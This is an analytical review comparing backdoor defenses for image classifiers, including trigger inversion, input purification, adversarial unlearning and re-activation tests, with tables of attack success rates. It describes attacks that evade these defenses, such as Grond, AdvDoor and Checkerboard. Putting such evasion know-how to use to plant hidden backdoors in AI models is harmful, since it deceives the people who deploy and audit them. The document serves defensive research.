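The share of flags that are correct depends on how common triggered images are. For BadNets, the filter caught 99.01% of triggered images, and 93.28% of its flags were correct. If half the test images carried a trigger, the filter must have flagged about 7% of the clean ones. If only one image in 1,000 had a trigger, about 1.4% of the same filter's flags would be correct. Sending every image through the purifier avoids this problem because nobody has to act on the flags.

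### REFINE's objection to inverting the trigger

A purifier learns only from the triggers that the generator produces. Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that this makes input cleaning fragile. If the recovered trigger is wrong, the purifier learns to remove a pattern that the attacker never uses. It may then leave the real trigger in place and damage the benign content of the image. In their Blended example on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF's recovered trigger looked wrong, and the purified image still contained much of the real pattern.

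Their measurements support the first part of this argument. The table compares the ASR after BTI-DBF (P) in the two studies and includes the result for REFINE, the alternative that Chen, Shao and colleagues propose. Both studies use subsets of ImageNet, with 100 classes in the first and 50 in the second.

| Dataset and attack | BTI-DBF (P), original study | BTI-DBF (P), REFINE study | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
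| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1.23% | 5.60% | 0.78% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 1.00% | 61.52% | 1.73% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 1.60% | 4.37% | 0.97% |
| CIFAR-10, LC | 1.11% | 88.92% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 7.90% | 6.17% | 1.81% |
| ImageNet, Blended | 1.41% | 97.67% | 1.11% |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 0.14% | 92.17% | 1.36% |

For the Blended attack, Xu and colleagues used random noise as the trigger, while Chen, Shao and colleagues used a picture of Hello Kitty at the same strength. A purifier may smooth away noise more easily than it can separate a faint picture from the rest of the image. This difference in triggers can't explain the failure on LC, which marks images with a small patch in both studies, or on WaNet with ImageNet.

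BTI-DBF (P) also did poorly against Blended on other networks, leaving an ASR of 36.97% on VGG16, 74.51% on DenseNet121 and 98.67% on a vision transformer. Repairs also failed in the BAN experiments and in one of Zhu and colleagues' two results, so Blended is a recurring weakness of BTI-DBF, despite the method's excellent scores against it in the original paper.

The claim that a wrong trigger damages benign content has less support. On CIFAR-10, the purifier lowered BA by 3.6 points for Blended and by 2.0 to 2.6 points for the other attacks. On ImageNet, it lowered BA by only 0.7 points for Blended but left the backdoor almost fully active. The greater danger for a defender is that the purifier appears harmless but fails to remove the backdoor.

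Inversion also works in some cases where simpler cleaning methods fail. One attack in the comparison, BATT, uses image rotation as its trigger. BTI-DBF (P) reduced its ASR to 4.80% on CIFAR-10. ShrinkPad and BDMAE, which masks parts of an image and fills them in, had no effect on it.

### Cleaning inputs without recovering a trigger

Chen, Shao and colleagues trace the difficulty to a conflict between two goals. A cleaner has to change a triggered image enough to alter the model's prediction, but it has to preserve the prediction on clean images. They support this with an inequality for a cleaner T and a model F with K classes:

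average of ‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the model's logits (its outputs before they are converted into probabilities) for the original images and for the cleaned images. It measures how far one set of logits would have to move to match the other. The factor α depends on how T transforms the images. If the cleaner barely changes the logits, it cannot change the predictions much, so a triggered image will keep the attacker's label.

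The inequality allows for a good purifier, one that changes triggered images a lot and clean ones very little. But a purifier can do that only if it can detect the trigger, which still requires an accurate inversion.

REFINE avoids the conflict by changing what the model's outputs mean. The defender first shuffles the labels at random so that no class keeps its own. For example, the output "cat" may now stand for "horse". The defender then trains a U-Net to transform images so that the unchanged model gives the right answer under the new labels. The U-Net must turn a horse image into something the model classifies as a cat, which requires heavy changes that are likely to destroy the trigger.

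Training uses the original model's predictions on clean images as labels, so it needs no correct labels. A second loss term keeps transformed images of the same class similar to one another.

REFINE kept ASR below 3% for all seven attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it lowered BA by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The low ASR depends on shuffling the labels. When Chen, Shao and colleagues trained the same network without shuffling, BA stayed high, but ASR was 70.76% for BadNets, 75.30% for Blended and 99.53% for WaNet.

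That test also shows that a U-Net trained only on clean images usually leaves the trigger working. The low ASRs of BTI-DBF (P) on BadNets and WaNet with CIFAR-10 are therefore probably due partly to the recovered triggers, not just to redrawing the image.

However, ASR may overstate how well REFINE works. Suppose the attacker's target is "airplane" and the trigger survives the transformation. The model outputs "airplane" for a triggered horse image, and REFINE maps that output to "frog". ASR doesn't count this error because "frog" isn't the attacker's label. A low ASR could therefore mean that REFINE destroyed the trigger or only that it redirected the backdoor to another class. The share of triggered images that receive their correct label would distinguish the two.

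REFINE also needs far more data than BTI-DBF. In a BadNets test on CIFAR-10, it lowered BA from 92.31% to 91.20% with the full dataset, and to 83.93% with 20% of it. BTI-DBF normally works with 5%, though the images must be correctly labeled. Training REFINE took about 37 minutes, compared with 15 for BTI-DBF (P).

A defender with that many unlabeled images may have the simpler option of training a fresh network to imitate the backdoored model's outputs on them. Chen, Shao and colleagues did this to test REFINE on models that reveal only their outputs. For six of the seven attacks, the copy had an ASR between 1.1% and 4.3% before they applied any defense, and its BA was at most 1.4 points lower than the original's. For the seventh, WaNet, the copy's ASR was 99.84%.

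## Does repair need the true trigger, and is the backdoor gone afterwards?

One reviewer of the BTI-DBF paper doubted that repair needs an accurate trigger. The reviewer argued that if the attacker's trigger is a yellow square of 3 by 3 pixels, unlearning yellow patches of various shapes and sizes should work better than unlearning only that exact square. In *Author Response (Reviewer tkgj)*, Xu and colleagues reply that older inversion methods often fail to find even the target class, and that unlearning a pattern for the wrong class is no better than choosing the pattern and the class at random.

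The reviewer and the researchers have different errors in mind. Recovering a variety of patterns helps only if those patterns work through the backdoor. In the toy model of horses and airplanes, squares of other sizes would still raise the backdoor channel z₂, so unlearning them would teach the model to ignore that channel for a wider range of inputs. If the search returns wings instead, they don't affect z₂, and unlearning them damages a feature the model needs.

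The results that Xu and colleagues report for FeatureRE on CIFAR-10 don't fully support their reply:

| Attack | Target identified by FeatureRE | ASR after FeatureRE's repair |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82% | 35.42% |
| Blended | 92% | 40.50% |
| LC | 88% | 10.49% |
| WaNet | 18% | 0.02% |
| IAD | 22% | 0.39% |
| BppAttack | 16% | 100% |

FeatureRE removed the WaNet and IAD backdoors although it rarely identified their target classes, and it was much worse at removing BadNets and Blended, whose targets it usually identified correctly. This isn't a direct test of the reply, because FeatureRE repairs a model by flipping suspected backdoor features, not by unlearning. The identification rates also cover ten models per attack, and the repair may have used one whose target was identified correctly. Still, the identification rate was a poor predictor of how well the repair worked.

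### I-BAU unlearns one shared perturbation

Some repair methods never look for the trigger. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced I-BAU, which solves

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of the average of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and δ for a single perturbation added to every clean image. The inner search looks for the δ that most increases the loss on the correct labels. The outer search changes the weights to reduce that loss.

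This objective doesn't include a target class, so one search can cover a backdoor with several targets. Zeng and colleagues regard the usual repair, inverting a trigger and then unlearning it, as a special case that solves the two problems separately.

The obvious procedure is to alternate between finding a universal adversarial perturbation and training on it. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times, and the ASR varied widely between runs. They explain that the standard algorithm adds up changes computed for individual images, and these can cancel out. They also say that alternating assumes each inner search finds the worst perturbation, which it rarely does.

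I-BAU corrects the weight update for this. If H(δ, θ) is the average loss above, the update follows

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first term is the effect of the weights on the loss while the perturbation stays fixed. The second accounts for how the perturbation would shift if the weights changed. The second term would be zero if the inner search had found a true maximum, so it matters because the search stops early. Calculating dδ/dθ exactly takes too much compute, so I-BAU approximates it with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

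This was enough on CIFAR-10. In the BTI-DBF comparison, I-BAU cut the ASR of BadNets to 1.33% and left a lower ASR than BTI-DBF (U) on four of the six attacks, although it lowered BA more on five. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, it left ASR at 98.91% for BadNets and 98.41% for Blended, even though BA for Blended fell from 72.38% to 53.47%. Larger images and more classes may offer more ways to raise the loss without using the backdoor, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

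### Choosing which adversarial examples to unlearn

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, argue that only some adversarial examples matter for repair. Their method, SAU, compares the model being repaired with a copy of the original backdoored model. Suppose a triggered horse image still makes the repaired model predict "airplane". The original model also predicts "airplane", so the image is a shared adversarial example, meaning that it fools both models into the same wrong answer. Any triggered image that still works after repair must be a shared adversarial example, provided the trigger fits within the limit on image changes.

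For each clean image, SAU searches for a change that fools both models and makes their predictions agree. It then fine-tunes the model with the usual loss on clean images plus

−log(1 − p(ỹ))

where ỹ is the wrong label that the original model gives the altered image, and p(ỹ) is the probability the repaired model assigns to that label. If p(ỹ) is 0.9, the loss is 2.30, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 0.11.

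On Tiny ImageNet, SAU left an ASR of 0.53% on BadNets and 0.06% on Blended, compared with 98.31% and 92.96% for I-BAU. But the added loss only encourages the repaired model to make different predictions from the original, whether or not they are correct. After the Blended repair, the model correctly labeled 25.27% of triggered images, about half its accuracy on clean ones.

A defender who uses SAU still has to guess how much the trigger changes a pixel. Wei and colleagues let the search change each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. WaNet's largest change to a pixel averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. SAU repaired the CIFAR-10 model but not the Tiny ImageNet one.

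*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler method, PBE. It generates ordinary untargeted adversarial examples, fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels, and then fine-tunes it on clean images. On CIFAR-10, this brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 1.5% for all five attacks tested. PBE also beat plain fine-tuning where that was weak, as with BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, where plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 99.26% and PBE left 1.65%.

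Mu and colleagues think PBE works because adversarial examples in a backdoored model resemble triggered images. The wrong predictions spread evenly over the classes in clean models, but more than 40% went to the attacker's target in backdoored ones. On WaNet, the average distance between the features of adversarial and triggered images was 48.13 when the adversarial images came from a clean model and 15.85 when they came from the backdoored one.

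*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports the opposite pattern, with the target among the least frequent predictions. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, only 1.03% of untargeted adversarial examples received the attacker's label. That backdoor had an ASR of 60.29%, compared with 99.50% in Mu and colleagues' model, but the target didn't stand out for BadNets either, which had an ASR of 97.30% in the same experiments. The adversarial attack settings may matter more than the backdoor's strength. Mu and colleagues chose them separately for each backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the backdoor type can't do.

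I-BAU, SAU and PBE show that a defender can lower the ASR without recovering the trigger or identifying its target. They are weaker evidence that unlearning arbitrary patterns would work, since each relies on perturbations that exploit the backdoor's shortcut. Their results also vary a lot. On CIFAR-10 models backdoored with IAD, the ASR after I-BAU was 9.63% in Xu and colleagues' experiments and 63.36% in Wei and colleagues'.

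### Alternative triggers after repair

All these results measure ASR with the attacker's original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* asks whether other changes to an image can still produce the same effect. It first estimates a backdoor direction in feature space:

d = (average triggered features − average clean features), scaled to length 1

In the toy model, a clean horse image has features (2, 0, 0) and a triggered one has (2, 3, 0), so d is (0, 1, 0), the backdoor channel. To check the estimate in a real network, the researchers took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and shifted their features along d, without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% after 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

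The researchers then measured how easily small changes to an image can reach the target class along this direction. Their probe searches for a separate change to each image within a fixed per-pixel limit and scores it on both the target prediction and the movement along d. Computing d requires the real trigger, so the probe can audit a repair in an experiment, but a defender normally couldn't run it.

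They applied it to ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 after repair by either BAN's fine-tuning with weight noise or NAD, which fine-tunes a model to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one.

| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
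| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| IAD | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Models that never had a backdoor scored about 10% with the original triggers, so most of these repairs look complete by the usual measure, but the alternative triggers still worked on most images.

Repairing models with the attacker's real trigger still left them vulnerable to other triggers. The researchers fine-tuned backdoored models for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the real trigger and their correct labels. The original trigger's ASR fell close to chance, except for IAD. Many alternative triggers found before the repair still worked, and a new search on the repaired models again found strong ones.

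Unlearning the alternatives themselves achieved even less, leaving them almost fully effective for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on CIFAR-10. Their success rate fell to 17.76% for IAD, but there was little to remove, because an ordinary targeted attack with the same pixel limit had reached only 22.34% on the IAD model before any repair.

### Surviving backdoor or ordinary weakness?

The answer depends largely on what counts as activating the backdoor. The paper first describes the backdoor region as part of the set of features that the model assigns to the target class, but later defines it as the whole set. Under the second definition, any change that produces the target prediction activates the backdoor.

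Success alone doesn't show that a change uses the backdoor, because a standard targeted attack succeeds about as often as the probe. Before repair, with changes limited to 32/255 (about an eighth of the brightness range), the probe succeeded on 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the backdoor. The standard attack, which aimed only for the target class and had no guidance from d, succeeded on 94% to 100%.

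Movement along d is better evidence, and the probe did move features further along d than the standard attack did. But the probe rewards that movement, so this is expected. The direction may also include ordinary features of the target class. Yang and colleagues found that IAD triggers make images more similar to real target-class images, which would make this overlap likely for IAD.

Running the same probe on clean models would help most. The researchers tested their clean models with the original triggers, found success rates near chance, and concluded that these models had no backdoor region, but they don't report the probe's success rate on these models. If the probe also reached the target class on 80% of images in a clean model, the 80.88% after BAN would be weak evidence that the backdoor survived.

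The pixel limit used after repair is also unclear, because the main text gives 32/255 for the probe while the appendix gives 8/255 as the default. A clean model would normally resist smaller changes better, so the same success rate would be more striking at 8/255.

### Re-activation compared with clean models

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a similar test with that control. They kept the attacker's trigger and searched for one small change to it, the same for all images, that would make it work again after repair. Each pixel could change by at most 5% of the brightness range. The table compares average success rates when the search had full access to the model.

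| Network and dataset | Clean models | Repaired models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 points |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 points |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 points |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 points |

Repaired models were easier to fool in all four settings, which supports the view that some of the backdoor survives. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the same procedure also worked on 85% of images in models that never had a backdoor, so most of its success there could come from ordinary adversarial weakness.

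The averages for repaired models also include repairs that failed even against the original trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, left Blended's original trigger with an ASR of 99.76%. For I-BAU alone, the average on CIFAR-10 was 84.77%, almost the same as for clean models, with individual attacks ranging from 21.78% for IAD to 99.63% for Blended. SAU's repairs left the original triggers with an average ASR of 2.09%, but its average with changed triggers was 91.48%, still above that of the clean models.

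An attacker who could only query the model was less successful. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average success rate was nearly the same on repaired models (59.93%) as on clean ones (56.98%). On Tiny ImageNet, it was 40.81% on repaired models and 14.02% on clean ones.

Zhu, Liang and Wu also looked for the backdoor inside the network. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares how the neurons most affected by the trigger respond to triggered images in different models. For each layer it is

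(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

where each S is the similarity of a model's activations to those of the original backdoored model. The coefficient is the average over layers, so a clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. If the similarity in one layer is 0.3 for a clean model, 0.8 for the repaired one and 1 for the backdoored one itself, that layer scores 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

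Repaired models kept substantial coefficients even when the original trigger had nearly stopped working. Coefficients were relatively low for I-BAU and SAU and high for FST, which resets the final layer. For most attacks, models with higher coefficients were also easier to re-activate. This link is more useful than the coefficients alone, because repaired models probably resemble the backdoored model partly because they start from its weights, unlike a separately trained clean model.

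### How quickly the backdoor comes back

Another test for remnants of a backdoor is how quickly a repaired model relearns it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, fine-tuned repaired CIFAR-10 models for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. A clean model barely learns the backdoor from so few examples, so a repaired model that learns it quickly probably retained part of it.

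All the repaired models in the table had an ASR below 6% before this test. The figures show the ASR afterwards. SSBA is an attack that hides a different pattern in each image, and the Blended trigger was random noise.

| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Repaired with the exact trigger | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
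| Repaired with I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| Repaired with BTI-DBF (U) | 100% | 99.8% | 68.57% | 99.97% |
| Repaired with PAM | 3.90% | 2.69% | 3.31% | 8.31% |

The best evidence that trigger accuracy matters comes from comparing BTI-DBF (U) with exact-trigger unlearning. Both passed the usual test, but only exact-trigger unlearning held up under a test that tries to restore the backdoor. Min and colleagues conclude that inversion doesn't yet recover all the backdoor features. The comparison somewhat favors the exact trigger, because the second test tries to restore the same pattern that exact-trigger unlearning taught the model to ignore.

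They also measured how far each repair had moved the model from the backdoored one, by mixing the weights of the two. With most repairs, the attack success rate had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored model made up half the mix. With exact-trigger unlearning, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored model made up more than 80%.

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), their own repair method, tries to achieve the same distance without the real trigger. It fine-tunes on clean images and the triggered images that BTI-DBF generates. At each step, it temporarily shifts the weights back toward the backdoored model, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted position, so training keeps working against it after the current model's ASR has dropped.

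PAM resisted relearning well even with BTI-DBF's inexact triggers, which weakens the case that repair needs an accurate trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, ASR after relearning averaged 7.48% for PAM, compared with 0.88% for exact-trigger unlearning. A better trigger still helped, but much of the backdoor's return after BTI-DBF (U) seems to come from how that method fine-tunes the model.

Relearning requires retraining the repaired model on poisoned data, which an attacker may not be able to arrange. Min and colleagues therefore also trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images, to make the repaired model respond as the relearned one did. Their first version also worked on clean models, which they attribute to ordinary adversarial weakness. The alternative-trigger experiments have the same ambiguity, since those triggers could be exploiting either the backdoor or ordinary adversarial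 weakness.

They then used a model repaired with the exact trigger as a stand-in for a clean one, and penalized changes that also fooled it. With this penalty, the ASR on repaired models rose by an average of 66 points. It stayed low on models that never had a backdoor, and similar changes had little effect on images without the trigger. Success therefore depended on both the attacker's trigger and a model that had once learned it, which is hard to explain by adversarial weakness alone.

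In Min and colleagues' experiments, models that had unlearned the exact trigger resisted relearning it, while *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* found that alternative triggers still worked after such unlearning. The two results are compatible, because a model that has learned to ignore one pattern can resist relearning it and still respond to others. The repair also lasted 20 epochs in Min and colleagues' experiments and five in the other study, so the shorter repair may have left more of the backdoor in place.

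## When are there no separate backdoor features to find?

BTI-DBF searches outside the features that clean images use, so it can work only if the backdoor relies at least partly on other features. An attacker who knows this can try to make the backdoor use the same features as clean images. Whether that defeats the method depends on how much of the trigger's effect comes through the shared features, and on whether the search can find the rest.

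### How much overlap the method can tolerate

In the toy model, a horse image has a horse score of 2, and the airplane score is z₂ + z₃. Clean images never activate z₂, but wings activate z₃. Suppose the attacker's trigger raises both z₂ and z₃, the generator finds a change that raises only z₂, and unlearning then removes z₂'s effect on the model's output.

| Effect of the trigger | Airplane score before repair | Airplane score after repair | Prediction after repair |
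|---|---|---|---|
| z₂ + 3 | 3 | 0 | Horse |
| z₂ + 2, z₃ + 1 | 3 | 1 | Horse |
| z₂ + 0.5, z₃ + 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Airplane |
| z₃ + 3 | 3 | 3 | Airplane |

Overlap between benign and backdoor features makes the repair fail only when the shared part of the trigger is strong enough to change the prediction by itself. In the last row, there is no separate backdoor feature to find, and the generator's objective penalizes the only change that would reproduce the trigger.

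The features of the target class are therefore the natural place to hide a backdoor. The model needs them to classify clean images of that class, so the mask keeps them as benign. They also already raise the target class's score, which is what the attacker wants.

### The original stress tests

Xu and colleagues tested five attacks that might make benign and backdoor features harder to separate. Adap-Blended gives some triggered training images their correct labels, which makes triggered and clean images less distinct in feature space. Adaptive BadNets targets the mask by retraining a backdoored model until the features outside the mask can also classify clean images. The composite attack combines benign features the model has already learned into a trigger. The natural backdoor attack uses objects already present in face photographs as triggers, and the chessboard trigger covers the whole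 image.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after unlearning | ASR after purifying inputs | BA before | BA after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blended | 81.46% | 1.85% | 4.84% | 94.68% | 92.28% |
| Adaptive BadNets | 99.98% | 0.78% | 5.32% | 92.52% | 91.05% |
| Composite | 97.10% | 1.88% | 4.50% | 92.79% | 90.63% |
| Natural, faces | 99.96% | 2.86% | 2.70% | 82.53% | 73.92% |
| Chessboard | 100% | 0.00% | 2.07% | 92.56% | 90.51% |

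Both defenses reduced ASR to about 5% or less in every case. These are good results for the repairs, but weaker evidence about the features, because they don't show whether the search identified the target class or how well fine-tuning on clean images alone would have done.

The composite result is the most surprising, because a fixed mask can't describe an unusual combination of ordinary features. Xu and colleagues think the soft mask could still separate the features even though they were partly mixed. Alternatively, the composite backdoor may have been easy to erase, as WaNet's was when Xu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on clean images.

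Adaptive BadNets is a weaker test than its name suggests, because the attacker trains against a single mask fitted in advance, while the defender fits a new mask to the finished model and, when unlearning, another in each later round. Xu and colleagues suspect that these repeated rounds helped the defender, and that features are hard to disguise.

A shortage of clean images may partly explain the accuracy lost on the face data. The MeGlass dataset has 1,710 people, and the defender received 5% of the 38,334 training images, or about one per person. Purifying the inputs, which leaves the model unchanged, lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, while unlearning lowered it by 8.6.

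### Triggers made from the target class's features

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind BAN, tests BTI-DBF (U) on a harder set of attacks. The set consists of 12 older attacks and a new one, Grond, which the paper introduces. Grond's trigger is a faint universal adversarial perturbation that contains features of the target class. The attacker also controls training and repeatedly weakens the neurons that look most suspicious, so that the backdoor spreads over many neurons instead of a few.

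The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 for Grond and the older attacks most relevant to separability. Plain fine-tuning used 1% of the training data and BTI-DBF (U) used 5%, so the comparison favors BTI-DBF.

| Attack | What might hide the backdoor | No repair | Plain fine-tuning | BTI-DBF (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blended | Some triggered training images have correct labels | 99.67% | 98.73% | 7.09% |
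| SSDT | The trigger works only on images from chosen classes | 90.30% | 0.70% | 1.40% |
| DFST | Training discourages simple trigger features | 100% | 2.07% | 22.34% |
| Narcissus | The trigger uses target-class features | 99.64% | 92.91% | 98.11% |
| AdvDoor | The trigger uses target-class features | 100% | 68.68% | 100% |
| Grond | The trigger uses target-class features, and the backdoor is spread out | 98.04% | 94.28% | 99.00% |

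The Adap-Blended result supports the original stress test and adds a comparison with plain fine-tuning. Fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor, while BTI-DBF (U) nearly removed it. The SSDT result is uninformative because fine-tuning on clean images was enough to remove the backdoor.

BTI-DBF (U) failed on all three attacks whose triggers contain features of the target class. Xu, Liu and colleagues gave AdvDoor the same trigger and target class as Grond, but without the step that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. BTI-DBF (U) still left AdvDoor's ASR at 100%, so the trigger alone was apparently enough to defeat the repair.

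Ordinary adversarial weakness can't explain most of the 100% ASR, even though AdvDoor's trigger is an adversarial perturbation and might also fool models without a backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues don't report the trigger's success rate on clean models. But another repair method, FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the model in a way that reduces unusually large weights, lowered AdvDoor's ASR to 1.23% while keeping accuracy at 92.18%.

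Defenses can still work when a trigger uses target-class features. Yang and colleagues used a different search and detected backdoors whose trigger was a dog's face and whose target class was "dog". The results for Narcissus also conflict, with Zhu and colleagues reporting an ASR of 1.44% after BTI-DBF (U), compared with 98.11% here. The failures are a reason for caution about this kind of trigger, but they don't establish that every such backdoor lacks separate features.

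BTI-DBF was also poor at detecting Grond. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained 20 models at each of three poisoning rates. BTI-DBF flagged 3 of the 20 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 5 at 1% and 3 at 0.5%. Neural Cleanse flagged 5, 2 and 1 at the same rates, and FeatureRE flagged none.

### Are Grond's features really inseparable?

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the loss on the features that a penalized mask keeps with the loss on those it leaves out. They found that WaNet, IAD and BppAttack had a much higher loss on the left-out features, while Grond, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blended had less prominent backdoor features by this measure. They conclude that prominent backdoor features make an attack easier to defend against.

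This measure doesn't predict well whether BTI-DBF (U) will work. Adap-Blended falls in the same group as Grond, but its ASR dropped to 7.09%. A high loss is also ambiguous because it could simply mean that the left-out features contain no useful information.

The other test uses the attacker's real trigger. It measures how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to an image:

average of ‖output of the neuron for x − output of the neuron for the triggered x‖

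The researchers then switched off every neuron whose change exceeded a threshold. For ten older attacks, they found a threshold that removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. For Grond, switching off the most reactive neurons also reduced accuracy on clean images.

This is better evidence of overlap because the test doesn't depend on the defender finding the trigger. Even with the exact trigger, there was no small group of neurons to remove safely. But the test still examines neurons one at a time. A backdoor could be a distinctive pattern across many shared neurons, which neither this pruning test nor BTI-DBF's mask can isolate.

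### Why Checkerboard differs from the chessboard test

*Checkerboard* (2026) seems to contradict the earlier chessboard result. Both attacks cover the whole image with alternating light and dark squares. BTI-DBF (U) removed the chessboard backdoor completely, but its generator found no consistent target class for Checkerboard on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The pattern is nearly all that the attacks have in common:

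| | Chessboard test | Checkerboard on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned images | Changed to the target class | Already correct |
| Poisoned training images | Not stated | 20 of 50,000 |
| Largest change to a pixel | Not stated | 10/255 of the brightness range |
| ASR before defense | 100% | 95.72% |
| What the test of BTI-DBF measured | ASR after repair | Predictions on generated images |

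The last row alone could account for some of the disagreement. A repair can succeed even when the search doesn't identify the target, as FeatureRE's results on WaNet and IAD showed. The chessboard test did not establish that BTI-DBF had recovered the pattern.

*Checkerboard* suggests that BTI-DBF failed because it relies on spatial separation, while this trigger overlaps with the image content everywhere. That explanation is doubtful, since BTI-DBF's mask isn't applied to regions of the image, and the chessboard trigger also covered every region.

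The low poisoning rate is a more plausible cause on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found that BTI-DBF missed most WaNet, IAD and BppAttack backdoors when the attacker poisoned as little data as possible. Checkerboard poisoned only 0.04% of the training set. Other detectors also had trouble with Checkerboard. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 0.96, below its threshold of 2, and the target class looked ordinary under MMBD.

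A low poisoning rate explains the ImageNet result less well. The attacker altered 520 images, which is only 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. The model may have learned the pattern as another feature of that class because it appeared on so many correctly labeled images. No experiment varies the labels, poisoning rate and trigger strength separately, so the cause is still unknown.

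A simpler explanation for the CIFAR-10 result could also be that the mask was filled with ones. The generated images looked the same as the clean ones, and the model's predictions were spread about evenly over the classes, which is exactly what such a mask would produce. If the mask was all ones, the experiment provides little evidence about whether separate features exist. Repeating it with the penalized mask would be a straightforward check.

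*Checkerboard* also reports that poisoned and clean training images overlap in feature space. The attack alters only images that already belong to the target class, so a poisoned airplane should resemble other airplanes. This overlap doesn't show how the features of a horse image change when the trigger is added, which is the comparison BTI-DBF needs.

A strong blur reduced the backdoor's attack success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to between 10% and 13% on the ImageNet subset. A coarser pattern and more poisoned images brought it back to between 51% and 71%. Blurring can therefore disable a trigger that inversion fails to find, at least until the attacker adapts.

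### A separate backdoor that the search still misses

A failed search does not prove that the features overlap. The clearest counterexample is DFBA, an attack that edits the weights of a finished model and runs the backdoor through a single neuron in each layer except the last. In 2025 experiments by Xu, Liu and colleagues, BTI-DBF (U) left DFBA's ASR at 100%, even though this backdoor should be ideal for a method that looks for separate backdoor features. Plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 10.10%.

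Even if the mask correctly marks that neuron as suspect, the generator may be unable to activate it. A neuron that outputs zero for negative totals gives the search no gradient while its total is below zero. Suppose the total is −5 on every clean image and rises above zero only with the exact trigger. A small change to the image might raise it to −4.9, but the output would still be zero, so the search would get no signal that the change had helped.

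The round 11 models from the TrojAI competition may be a less extreme example. BTI-DBF did poorly on them, but overlapping features are unlikely to be the whole reason, because a search restricted to patches could often reach the backdoor. Most of the reliable patches that Reese and colleagues found for classes with a planted trigger led to the attacker's label.

### Measuring separation directly

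*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten attacks on four datasets for traces in the images, features and weights. It found that every attack was conspicuous in at least one of the three. Two of its authors also worked on BAN and Grond.

Two of its measures concern features. The silhouette score compares poisoned and clean training images after a projection of their features. It is close to 1 when they form two tight, separate groups and close to 0 when they overlap. The other measure, DSWD, is a distance between the features of clean test images and triggered ones, taken along the directions that best tell them apart. These are results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

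| Attack | Share of images poisoned | ASR | Silhouette score | DSWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 100% | 0.507 | 2.01 |
| WaNet | 5% | 98.5% | 0.382 | 1.83 |
| Grond | 5% | 92.9% | 0.435 | 1.82 |
| Adap-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 0.254 | 0.765 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 |
| Adap-Blended | 0.3% | 87.9% | 0.149 | 2.10 |
| Narcissus | 0.3% | 98.9% | −0.007 | 1.90 |
| DFBA | None | 100% | Not defined | 15.2 |

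Tajalli and colleagues warn that triggered images may stay close to clean ones only because the model never learned the backdoor properly. Adap-Patch, which is related to Adap-Blended but uses patches, has by far the smallest DSWD in the table at a poisoning rate of 5%, but the attack works on only 30.1% of images. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, where the attack does work, its DSWD is about the same as WaNet's.

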